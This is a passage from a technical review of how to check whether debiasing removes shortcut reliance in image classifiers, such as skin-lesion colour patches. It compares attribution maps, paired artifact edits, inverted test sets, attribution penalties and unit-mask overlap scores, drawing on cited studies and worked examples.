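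The paper sets out to examine the removal of harmful biases from the network's internal representations, but it measures only maps, accuracy and EqualizedOdds. In *DetoxAI*, a paper on the software used in the experiment, Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues (2025) write that every method except threshold optimisation modifies internal representations. The methods do act on those representations, but a modified layer can still encode neckties. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, later wrote that most of the methods eliminated the network's "undesirable focus on biases". He based this on inspection of the maps and on better fairness scores.

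These measurements don't show whether a layer still encodes neckties. The maps would look much the same whether the early layers had stopped detecting neckties or the later layers had only stopped using them. The second possibility is plausible for RR-ClArC, because it penalises the slope of the output along a concept direction, which need not make the feature less decodable. This penalty may also reduce the feature's relevance in an LRP map fairly directly, since LRP depends heavily on slopes.

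The output measure, EqualizedOdds, is also limited because it compares different people rather than the same face with and without a necktie. In CelebA, neckties are strongly associated with men, so a smaller gap could come partly from weaker reliance on other features that men tend to share. Those features may lie outside the rectangle or, like collars and shirts, inside it.

### Tests with known shortcuts

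To test how far a map can be trusted, researchers can train one network that relies on an artifact and another that does not, then compare their maps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a small teaching experiment of this kind, with a marker in a five-by-five-pixel corner. For a network that had learned to use the marker, the highest point of the map fell inside the corner in 96% of marked images with a gradient-based method and 100% with GradCAM. In images without the marker, the highest point still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time with the gradient-based method and 92% with GradCAM. These maps were good at revealing a shortcut whose location the experimenters knew.

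Harder tests gave worse results. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added one of three artifacts to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The networks were trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. The researchers then added the artifact to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant on the artifact if this moved more than 85% of the images into the artifact's class, and as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for every artifact and class.

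They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They considered values between 0.5 and 0.7 moderate and values above 0.75 high. The table shows their results for the hospital tag with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a modified gradient method. Each cell lists the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Maps compared | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
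|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Reliant and normal networks, both on images without a tag | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

The maps of reliant networks marked the tag, but the maps of normal networks often did too. For dog breeds, Integrated Gradients barely separated the two kinds of network (0.79 against 0.77). On images without a tag, the Guided Backprop maps of the two networks looked fairly similar, so an inspector would have little reason to suspect the reliant one. The Integrated Gradients maps differed more, but an inspector could not infer from the difference alone that the network relied on a tag absent from the image. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on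 background blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For the network that relied on spurious features, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation. It was 3 among those who saw gradient-based maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious features. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts instead of maps.

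When an artifact is known and visible, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain it, for the class it accompanied in training. For skin lesions, this means mapping the "benign" score on images with patches. Researchers who set out to remove a patch already know what to look for, but debiasing could also shift a network's reliance to another artifact, such as surgical ink, that nobody has thought to check. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut a network uses consistently may not show up in every map, so it helps to look at many images.

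### Relevance on watermarks

In a more recent experiment that isolates the false alarms, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In a balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in a third version it did not appear. The table shows each network's AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

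| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first kind of network clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since it did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class. The networks trained on balanced data performed almost equally well on all three tests. If attribution maps reveal shortcuts, they should assign much more relevance to the watermark for the first kind of network than for the second.

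Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two variants of LRP. They divided the average absolute relevance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of the network's training data. The ratio was highest in the networks trained only on images without watermarks.

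The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% or 3% when they compared the first two kinds of network. This is partly because the calculation includes images without watermarks, where we would expect little difference. But even of the variation not due to the watermark's presence, whether it predicted the class explains only about 5% to 10%.

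Brightness seems to explain much of the effect. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But with LRP-ε and one other method, the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area in all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients also showed a decrease in the two kinds that were trained on watermarked images. This fits how these methods multiply slopes by pixel values. The other two methods still gave the watermark extra relevance, possibly because of its sharp edges.

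Some of the relevance on the watermark may still reflect a real effect on the output. The scores of networks that had never seen a watermark dropped from 0.898 to 0.847 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar marks did affect them. Networks trained on balanced data may also have used the watermark to work out what lay beneath it, which would help them classify the animal. An attribution map cannot distinguish either of these effects from a learned shortcut.

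The study used one simple type of network and default settings for each method. It also used absolute relevances, which discard the direction of an effect, so signed maps might separate the networks better. The result applies more to the amount of relevance in a region than to changes in that amount. In the necktie experiment, each image stayed the same while the network changed, so the necktie's brightness alone cannot explain the drop. But Clark and colleagues also compared different networks on identical images, and found little difference between those with and without the shortcut.

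### What a marked or clean region supports

An artifact marked in an attribution map is a reason to test whether the network uses it. The mark alone doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut, because the artifact may simply be bright, have sharp edges or be unfamiliar to the network. A debiased network may therefore have stopped using an artifact that its map still marks.

A mark on an attribution map is more informative when compared with other networks' maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks them by average attribution across a dataset. It then compares the ranking for the network under test with the rankings for two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. The balanced network shows how much relevance a region receives without the shortcut. A debiased network should therefore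 place about as much relevance on the artifact as a network that never learned to rely on it. That amount may be well above zero.

A map that shows no attribution on an artifact is evidence against reliance only if the image contains the artifact and the map explains the class the artifact favours. Even then, the map can fail to show a dependence. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a score for "benign" works this way, and an image has a value of 1 for a regular border and 3 for a patch, so the score is 1. The baseline is 0 for both inputs. The border value is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients attributes the full score to the border and nothing to the patch, even though removing the patch would lower the score to 0. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders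 in which the inputs could be added, would attribute half the score to each.

Such disagreements between methods are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. It therefore makes sense to check a debiased network with several methods, especially if training directly penalised one kind of map. Someone can also deliberately make a map look clean while barely changing the network's predictions.

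Agreement between methods would still not be proof. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) examines methods that, like Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness and treat features separately when a model does not combine them. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of model, these methods cannot be guaranteed to identify spurious features better than random guessing without strong assumptions about the data or the training procedure. The corner-marker experiment shows that maps can still work well, but the theorem means that confidence in a clean map has to come from evidence about the particular network and artifact, such as how adding or removing the artifact affects the output.

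## Adding, removing and swapping the artifact

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses an artifact is to change the artifact and see whether the output changes. Researchers can do this with single images, by pasting a coloured patch beside a lesion or painting one out, or with a whole test set, by changing which class the patches appear with. Neither test needs access to the network's layers, but both can miss a dependence if they leave out certain combinations of lesion and patch.

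### The same image with and without the artifact

A paired test runs the network on two versions of an image that differ only in the artifact. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect as

Δ = *z_c*(*x*) − *z_c*(*x*′),

where *x* is the image with the artifact, *x*′ is the same image without it, and *z_c* is the score of the class that the network predicts for *x*. A positive Δ means that the artifact supports the prediction. The predicted class may still be the same for both versions, because the rest of the image can be enough to support it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of malignancy from 0.9 to 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. The diagnosis does not change, but the same patch could push a less obvious melanoma below the threshold. It therefore makes sense to record changes in the score as well as in the diagnosis.

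Wang and Lu keep only the pairs in which Δ exceeds a minimum, because they study cues that affect the prediction. A test of debiasing should keep every pair, because the pairs in which the artifact has no effect on the prediction are the evidence that debiasing worked.

Penzel and Denzler describe a graded version of the test, which gradually blends real patches into melanoma images. It used ten melanoma images that the networks had classified correctly, with five patches for each. As the patches were blended in, a ResNet18 trained on data in which half the benign moles had patches began to misclassify the melanomas. Networks trained on skin images without patches were unaffected. Networks with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, were more sensitive to the patches than those trained on patch-free skin images. A network can therefore be somewhat sensitive to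 patches without a correlation in the skin data, so it helps to run the same test on a network that could not have learned the shortcut.

The artifact can also be added to an image without a lesion. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examines the blue and purple marks that dermatologists draw on skin before a biopsy, which can serve as a shortcut for malignancy. The paper confirms the shortcut by adding such marks to computer-generated images of plain skin. Because these images contain no lesion, the marks cannot affect the prediction by covering part of one. But this test does not measure how much a mark affects the prediction when a lesion is also present.

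Removing an artifact is harder because something has to fill the gap. According to *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), Nauta and colleagues inpainted patches before retraining and also used inpainting to test how removing a patch affects predictions. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) instead covers each patch with clean skin copied from elsewhere. It also reports a classifier with 87.5% accuracy on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them. This difference is weaker evidence than a paired test would give, because the two groups contain different lesions and every ISIC image with a patch is benign.

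### Balanced and inverted test sets

A test set can keep the correlation from training, leave the artifact out, balance it across the classes or invert the correlation. These choices can give very different accuracies for the same network. Consider a network with two outputs,

benign = 1 and malignant = 2*c* − 3*a*,

where *c* is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, and *a* is 1 if the image contains a patch and 0 if not. The network predicts the class with the larger output.

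| Image | Benign output | Malignant output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign, patch | 1 | −3 | benign |
| benign, no patch | 1 | 0 | benign |
| malignant, no patch | 1 | 2 | malignant |
| malignant, patch | 1 | −1 | benign (wrong) |

With equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, this network is 100% accurate both on data with the training correlation and on data without patches. Its accuracy is 75% on a balanced set and 50% on an inverted one, where it misses every malignant lesion. Accuracy on data without patches is misleading here because the network fails only when a malignant lesion appears with a patch.

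An attribution map of the benign output would not show the problem either. The benign output is always 1, so its slope with respect to *a* is zero, yet adding a patch to a malignant lesion changes the decision. The dependence is in the other output, the malignancy score, which is 3 points higher without a patch than with one. Hesse and colleagues call this kind of dependence an encoded absence.

A network can reach this state without changing any of its predictions. Suppose its outputs before debiasing are benign = 1 + 3*a* and malignant = 2*c*. The difference between them is 1 + 3*a* − 2*c*, the same as in the network above, and the class probabilities depend only on this difference. A penalty on the benign output's attribution could therefore fall to zero because the patch term has moved to the malignant output.

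Ross and colleagues' penalty would be harder to satisfy this way because it uses log probabilities, which depend on both outputs. For a benign image with a patch, the probability of "benign" is 0.98, and the slope of the summed log probabilities with respect to *a* is about −2.9. Penalising the malignant output's attribution on the same image would also work, since that output's slope is −3. Neither remedy requires images of malignant lesions with patches.

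Inverted test sets expose such a network, but a low score on them can have more than one cause. With two classes, every error matches the class the artifact suggests, whether the artifact caused it or the lesion was hard to classify. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) separates these causes in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In training, task A appears with visual cue A and task B with cue B, and the test swaps the cues. The "shortcut rate" is the percentage of these test runs in which the robot attempts the task matching the cue instead of the instructed one, so attempting the right task and failing does not count. For a two-class skin-lesion classifier, the closest equivalent is to compare accuracy on the same lesions with and without a patch.

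### An attribution penalty tested on inverted data

Hesse and colleagues made this comparison on images of skin lesions. They drew class-balanced subsets from ISIC 2020, with 1,168 images for training and 524 for evaluation. They added a synthetic coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. Using synthetic patches made the correlation between patch and class stronger than in the original archive, and let them put patches on either class in the evaluation images.

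They fine-tuned a pretrained variant of ResNet-50 on these images in three ways. One used only the ordinary classification loss. Another added a penalty on the attribution for the correct class inside the artifact mask. The last also penalised the attribution for the other class, giving the loss

L = BCE + λ (|*A*(*x*, *t*)*P*(*x*)| + |*A*(*x*, *t*′)*P*(*x*)|) / (|*P*(*x*)| + 10⁻⁵).

BCE is the classification loss, *P* is the mask, *A* is an Integrated Gradients map, *t* is the correct class and *t*′ is the other class. As in ISIC itself, the penalty acts only on benign images. The single-penalty version uses 2|*A*(*x*, *t*)*P*(*x*)| in the bracket to keep the penalty's overall weight comparable. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. The last column gives the relative attribution on the patch in evaluation images with the training correlation.

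| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Attribution on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, no penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Patches, penalty for correct class | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% | 0.08 |
| Patches, penalty for both classes | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% | 0.07 |
| No patches | – | 84% | 77% | – | – |

The network trained without a penalty relied almost entirely on the patch. It classified nearly all patch-free images as malignant, so its average accuracy on them was 51%. The penalty for the correct class cut attribution on the patch from 0.40 to 0.08 and raised average accuracy on patch-free images to 77%. Both results suggest that debiasing largely worked.

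The network classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch but only 17% with one, so the patch changed the diagnosis for at least 71% of them. Accuracy on benign lesions rose from 66% to 96% with a patch, so the patch pushed both classes towards "benign". If it had merely disturbed the network, we would expect accuracy to fall for both. Maps of the malignant output on benign images with patches showed strong negative attribution on the patches, as we would expect from the two-output example. In a separate check on the same task, adding patches to malignant images lowered the average malignant output from −0.06 to −0.73.

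Penalising the attribution for both classes raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 17% to 43%, yet the two penalised networks had almost the same attribution on the patch, 0.08 and 0.07.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the double penalty "successfully removes the bias" because average accuracy on patch-free images reached 81%, the same as for a network trained without patches. But the share of malignant lesions the network detects still falls from 88% to 43% when a patch appears, which shows that it relies strongly on patches. In the two-output example, reducing the weight on *a* from 3 to 0.5 would have a similar partial effect. With a patch, a clear malignancy with *c* = 1 would score 1.5 and stay above the benign output of 1, but a fainter one with *c* = 0.7 would drop from 1.4 to 0.9, below the benign output.

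Although the averages match, the accuracies for each class differ. On patch-free images, the network with the double penalty correctly classified 74% of benign lesions and 88% of malignant ones, compared with 84% and 77% for the network trained without patches. The double-penalty network therefore classified more of these images as malignant, as we would expect if the absence of a patch still made it more likely to predict malignancy. The difference is only suggestive, because accuracies varied by several percentage points between runs. The researchers also chose the penalty strength λ that performed best on unbiased data, so the patch-free accuracy benefits from that choice.

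Hesse and colleagues do not report how the network trained without patches performs on malignant lesions with patches, so we can't tell how much of the 45-point drop would occur in a network that had never learned the shortcut.

Accuracy on patch-free images was even less informative when the researchers applied the bias to only half of the training samples:

| Training | Patch-free accuracy | Inverted accuracy |
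|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 41% |
| Penalty for correct class | 83% | 46% |
| Penalty for both classes | 83% | 64% |

The network without a penalty did as well on patch-free images as a successfully debiased network should. This is probably because a weaker correlation forces the network to learn about the lesion, although the patch can still override what it has learned. The original ISIC archive resembles this case because fewer than half of its benign images have patches.

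The researchers also repeated the main experiment with a vision transformer, a different type of image network. Inverted accuracy rose from 16% without a penalty to 56% with the single penalty and 60% with the double one. Penalising the second class helped here too, but much less.

### Do better explanation scores mean better accuracy?

In an early study from 2022, Friedrich and colleagues compared explanation scores with accuracy for six correction methods. Four penalise attribution on the artifact, each with a different attribution method. The fifth rewards attribution on the object, and the sixth adds copies of training images with the artifact's pixels randomised. For each corrected network, the researchers measured the percentage of the artifact's pixels that an attribution map marked as important.

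The table shows their results for small pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade corresponded to the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without squares reached 89.1% accuracy. The last three columns give the percentage of the square that each kind of attribution map marked.

| Correction method | Test accuracy | Input gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
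|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Copies with randomised artifact | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |
| Penalty using influence functions | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Reward for attribution on the object | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |

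Scores tracked accuracy only for some kinds of map. The penalty on GradCAM produced by far the best GradCAM score, but its accuracy was nine points below that of the method that randomised the artifact. The LIME scores ranked the networks in almost the same order as accuracy did. LIME works by hiding parts of an image, so it is close to a removal test itself. None of the penalties acted on LIME maps, which may also have made the LIME scores more reliable.

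Accuracy can also improve while a map gets worse. In one experiment with handwritten digits, rewarding attribution on the digit raised accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, but the share of the square marked in GradCAM maps also rose by 8 points.

On skin lesions, the penalty on GradCAM reduced the share of the patch that was marked from 35.2% to 0.9% in GradCAM maps and from 63.6% to 34.7% in LIME maps. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%, and none of the other methods improved it. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the methods work even when accuracy does not rise. But they excluded all images with patches from the test set, and the half-biased experiment of Hesse and colleagues shows that a network can do well on such a test while relying heavily on patches. We therefore can't tell from the unchanged accuracy whether the penalty worked.

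Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from the information in the masks. They gave each method masks that marked an irrelevant strip of the image instead of the square. On the digits, the penalty on contextual decomposition still raised accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 with correct masks. This network did rely less on the square, but little of that change came from the masks marking the square's location.

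A newer study by Dembinsky and colleagues covers more kinds of shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds so that a coloured square, the type of background or an overall colour tint predicted the class. For testing, they assigned these cues at random. Methods that constrain attribution increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose each method's strength to maximise accuracy on the randomised test, so poor tuning for accuracy is unlikely to explain the small gains.

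They also tested the networks on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A negative result means the network classifies better from the shortcut alone than from the clothing alone. For ResNet18 networks without any correction, the result was negative for the coloured square even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images. Training on the clothing alone shifted the networks most clearly away from the square. It worked less well for the colour tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

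### Limits of edited images

An inserted artifact can look unnatural, with abrupt edges or lighting that does not match the skin. The output may then change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the network has no shortcut. Hesse and colleagues controlled for this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They pasted eight small patches near the borders of correctly classified images. Patches chosen because they suppressed an important channel changed 84% of the predictions, while random patches in the same places changed 8%. When the chosen patches were prevented from increasing any unit's activation, and so could only suppress, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. For skin lesions, a similar control would be to paste in a patch of ordinary skin of the same size with equally sharp edges.

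Removing an artifact can also damage useful information. Wang and Lu removed the misleading cue from the input of networks trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on images where the cue agreed with the label fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. Some loss is expected because the cue had helped the networks classify those images, but the editing may also have contributed. Wang and Lu exclude pairs in which the removal fails, substantially changes other content or leaves obvious traces.

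These tests also cover only the artifacts that someone thought to edit. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attribution on patches, a map from one skin-lesion network highlighted the dark corners of an image, a possible shortcut they had not previously identified. Adding and removing patches would not have revealed it.

Even when a well-made edit leaves the output unchanged, the patch may still be decodable from the network's layers. Wang and Lu therefore measure the change in activations at each layer separately from the change in output. The probabilities can also stay the same while the logits change. With benign = 1 + 3*a* and malignant = 2*c* + 3*a*, adding a patch raises both logits by 3, so the difference between them, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same.

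## Overlap between active units and artifact masks

To find units that respond to a patch, researchers can measure how much of the image area where each unit is most active lies on the patch. This measure, called unit-mask overlap, requires a mask for each image but no edited images.

### From a heatmap to a score

Le and colleagues use a version that they call the neuron spurious score. They calculate it for each unit in four steps:

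1. Run the network on an image and compute a heatmap of where the unit responds.
2. Keep only the pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region.
3. Divide the number of active pixels inside the artifact mask by the total number of active pixels.
4. Repeat for *N* images and take the average.

As a formula, the score of unit *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ [Σ(*b*ᵢⱼ ⊙ *m*ⱼ) / Σ*b*ᵢⱼ].

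Here *b*ᵢⱼ is 1 at the active pixels of unit *i* in image *j* and 0 elsewhere, *m*ⱼ is the artifact mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each inner sum is over the pixels of one image.

An older measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the same overlap by the number of pixels that lie in the active region, the mask or both. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used it to find out which visual concepts the units of a network detect. They add up the pixels over all images before dividing:

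IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|,

where *M* is the unit's active region in an image and *L* is the set of pixels that people have labelled with the concept.

Suppose an image has 400 pixels and a patch covers 50 of them. A unit is active on 40 pixels, and 30 of these lie on the patch. Its neuron spurious score for this image is 30/40 = 0.75. The active region and the mask together cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. If the active pixels were scattered at random, the expected score would be 50/400 = 0.125.

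The two measures differ most for a unit that covers only part of the artifact. A unit with five active pixels, all on the patch, has a score of 1 but an IoU of only 0.1.

Bau and colleagues compared every unit with 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and they counted the unit as a detector if its IoU with a concept was above 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it looks because the high activation threshold limits how high the IoU can go. In images of 400 pixels, 0.5% is two pixels per image on average. If every image contained a 50-pixel patch, a unit active only on patches would reach an IoU of at most 2/50 = 0.04.

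For the top convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, human raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

### Overlap after last-layer retraining

Le and colleagues used 50 training images to calculate the neuron spurious score for the units that feed the final classifier. In a ResNet18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.8. Units above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and units below 0.2 to the lesion. Units in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

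An image without a patch adds nothing to the score, so a score of 0.8 requires at least 40 of the 50 images to contain a patch. In ISIC, all training images with patches are benign. We can therefore learn little from the scores about how the units behave on malignant lesions or on images without patches.

Le and colleagues then applied Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, which can set many of the classifier's weights to zero. They tested it on ResNet18 and on a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, with these results before and after retraining:

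| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Mean score | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ISIC | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 | 80% |
| ResNet18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 | 52% |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 | 89% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 | 37% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by at least 20 points in every case, while the mean score barely moved. An individual unit's score cannot change, because it depends only on the frozen layers. The small differences in the mean presumably arise because the mean after retraining covers only the units that the classifier still uses. On ISIC, the units the classifier kept were about as focused on patches as the ones it dropped. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining works by combining the units differently and does not truly eliminate the spurious features the network has learned.

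This is good evidence that last-layer retraining does not work simply by discarding the patch units. But the patch could still have less influence on the output than before, because the mean score does not depend on the size of each unit's weight. Suppose the classifier uses a patch-focused unit with a score of 0.8 and another unit with a score of 0.2, both with a weight of 1. If retraining reduces the patch-focused unit's weight to 0.01, the mean score stays at 0.5, although that unit now contributes only a hundredth as much to the output.

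The scores also can't be compared directly between datasets, because the masks differ in size. In Waterbirds, the mask covers the entire background. If a bird fills a quarter of the image, a randomly placed active region would score about 0.75, so a mean of 0.45 would suggest that the units respond disproportionately to the bird. On ISIC, where a patch usually covers much less of the image, a mean of 0.40 suggests a strong focus on patches. Le and colleagues do not report the score expected by chance on either dataset.

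Comparisons between networks are just as difficult. Before retraining, the transformer relied on patches more than ResNet18 did (its worst-group accuracy was 16%, against 37% for ResNet18), yet its mean score on ISIC was much lower. Le and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention, which combines information from the whole image, spreads each unit's heatmap over a wide area.

The transformer's last layer seemed to contain information about patches despite its low mean score. When Le and colleagues projected the layer's representations onto a plane, the images seemed to group more by whether they contained a patch than by diagnosis. Benign and malignant lesions without patches were mixed together.

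### Switching off units and pruning connections

If a few units carried all the information about patches, switching those units off should stop the network from relying on patches. Le and colleagues tried this in ResNet18 by zeroing the classifier's weights on all units with scores above 0.7. They also tested whether they could isolate the part of the network responsible for one group of images. To do this, they froze the trained weights and used data without that group to learn which weights to keep. The table shows accuracy on each group of ISIC test images.

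| Change to the network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring units off | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer fine-tuned on balanced data | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| High-scoring units off, then fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |
| Subnetwork learned without benign images with patches | 93% | 93% | 49% | 45% |
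| Subnetwork learned without benign images without patches | 18% | 99% | 87% | 62% |

Switching off the high-scoring units raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches by only three points. Fine-tuning the last layer helped more, and doing both raised accuracy to 56%. But Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining method, whose settings are tuned for accuracy across groups, reached a worst-group accuracy of 71% without specifically removing patch units. The weights on the remaining units therefore seem to matter more than the presence of a few units that respond almost only to patches. Many units with middling scores also respond to patches, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find every unit that encodes the spurious feature.

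Pruning throughout the network had a much larger effect on the scores. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduced PruSC, which freezes the trained weights and learns a binary mask over them. Each weight starts with a high probability of being kept, and training lowers that probability unless the weight helps to classify the images or to separate them in the desired way.

PruSC needs no labels for the spurious feature because networks tend to place images with the same spurious feature close together in their representations. In a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, for example, the images of people without blond hair formed clusters that matched attributes such as age and beards. PruSC finds such clusters automatically, then learns a mask that pushes images with the same spurious feature apart and draws images of the same class together.

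In ResNet18 trained on ISIC, PruSC removed 65% of the last layer's weights and 48% of all weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, and the mean score fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Unlike last-layer retraining, PruSC changes the earlier layers, so it can weaken a unit's response to patches. But the mean would also fall if PruSC only disconnected the highest-scoring units and left the others unchanged, so the mean alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

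PruSC and last-layer retraining reached almost the same worst-group accuracy (73% and 71%), but their mean overlap scores were 0.18 and 0.39. A network can therefore perform well on the worst group while using many units that respond to patches. The difference in overlap matters mainly if another team plans to reuse the layer.

Patches had little effect on the subnetwork learned without benign images that contained them. The difference in accuracy between malignant lesions with and without patches shrank from 20 percentage points to 4. Accuracy was the same for benign lesions with and without patches, though the paper gives it as 93% in a chart and 99% in the text. However, accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the connections that encode patches also carry information about malignancy.

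That is plausible, but pruning itself might cause some of the loss. A subnetwork pruned to the same extent using all the training groups would show how much, but the paper does not report one. The paper's subnetwork may also simply be more likely to predict "benign".

They interpret the last row of the table as evidence that the network contains a separate component for benign lesions, because removing patch-free benign images from the data lowered accuracy on that group from 92% to 18%. But the procedure may instead have kept connections that detect patches because they were enough to separate the classes. In the remaining data, every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant lesion did. The resulting subnetwork correctly classified 99% of benign lesions with a patch but only 18% of those without one, as we would expect if it relied more heavily on the shortcut.

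### Thresholds, masks and heatmaps

The score of a unit depends on how much of its heatmap the threshold keeps. Take the unit from the earlier example, with the same 50-pixel patch, and suppose its ten most active pixels all lie on the patch:

| Active pixels kept | Pixels on the patch | Neuron spurious score | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

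The unit is the same in every row, but its score could count as high, middling or fairly low depending on the threshold. Le and colleagues do not state the threshold they used. A convincing comparison between networks would give results for several thresholds.

The score also depends on how the mask is drawn. An ellipse fills about 79% of the rectangle around it. If a unit's active region matches the rectangle around an elliptical patch, the unit scores about 0.79 with an exact mask of the patch and 1 with a rectangular mask. Le and colleagues also show a unit that seems to respond to the edge of a patch. Its active region lies mostly just outside the mask, so its score is low even though it probably detects patches. Widening the mask slightly would identify such units but would also raise the score expected by chance.

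The heatmap's low resolution causes a subtler problem. Le and colleagues compute heatmaps with GradCAM, which is itself an attribution method. In ResNet18, each unit that feeds the final classifier is the average of one channel in the last convolutional layer. If GradCAM uses that layer, the heatmap for a unit is the activation map of its channel. For an image 224 pixels wide, this map has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. If a 16 × 16 pixel patch lies inside one cell and the whole cell is active, the patch fills only a quarter of the active region, so the score is 0.25. Each cell also draws on a much larger part of the image, so its position only roughly shows what activated it.

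Transformers have no such simple link between a unit and a place in the image. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) compare GradCAM with a more direct measurement. A ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 squares, called tokens, and can process the image with some of them missing. Kang and colleagues removed one token at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell:

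influence of token *k* = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token *k*.

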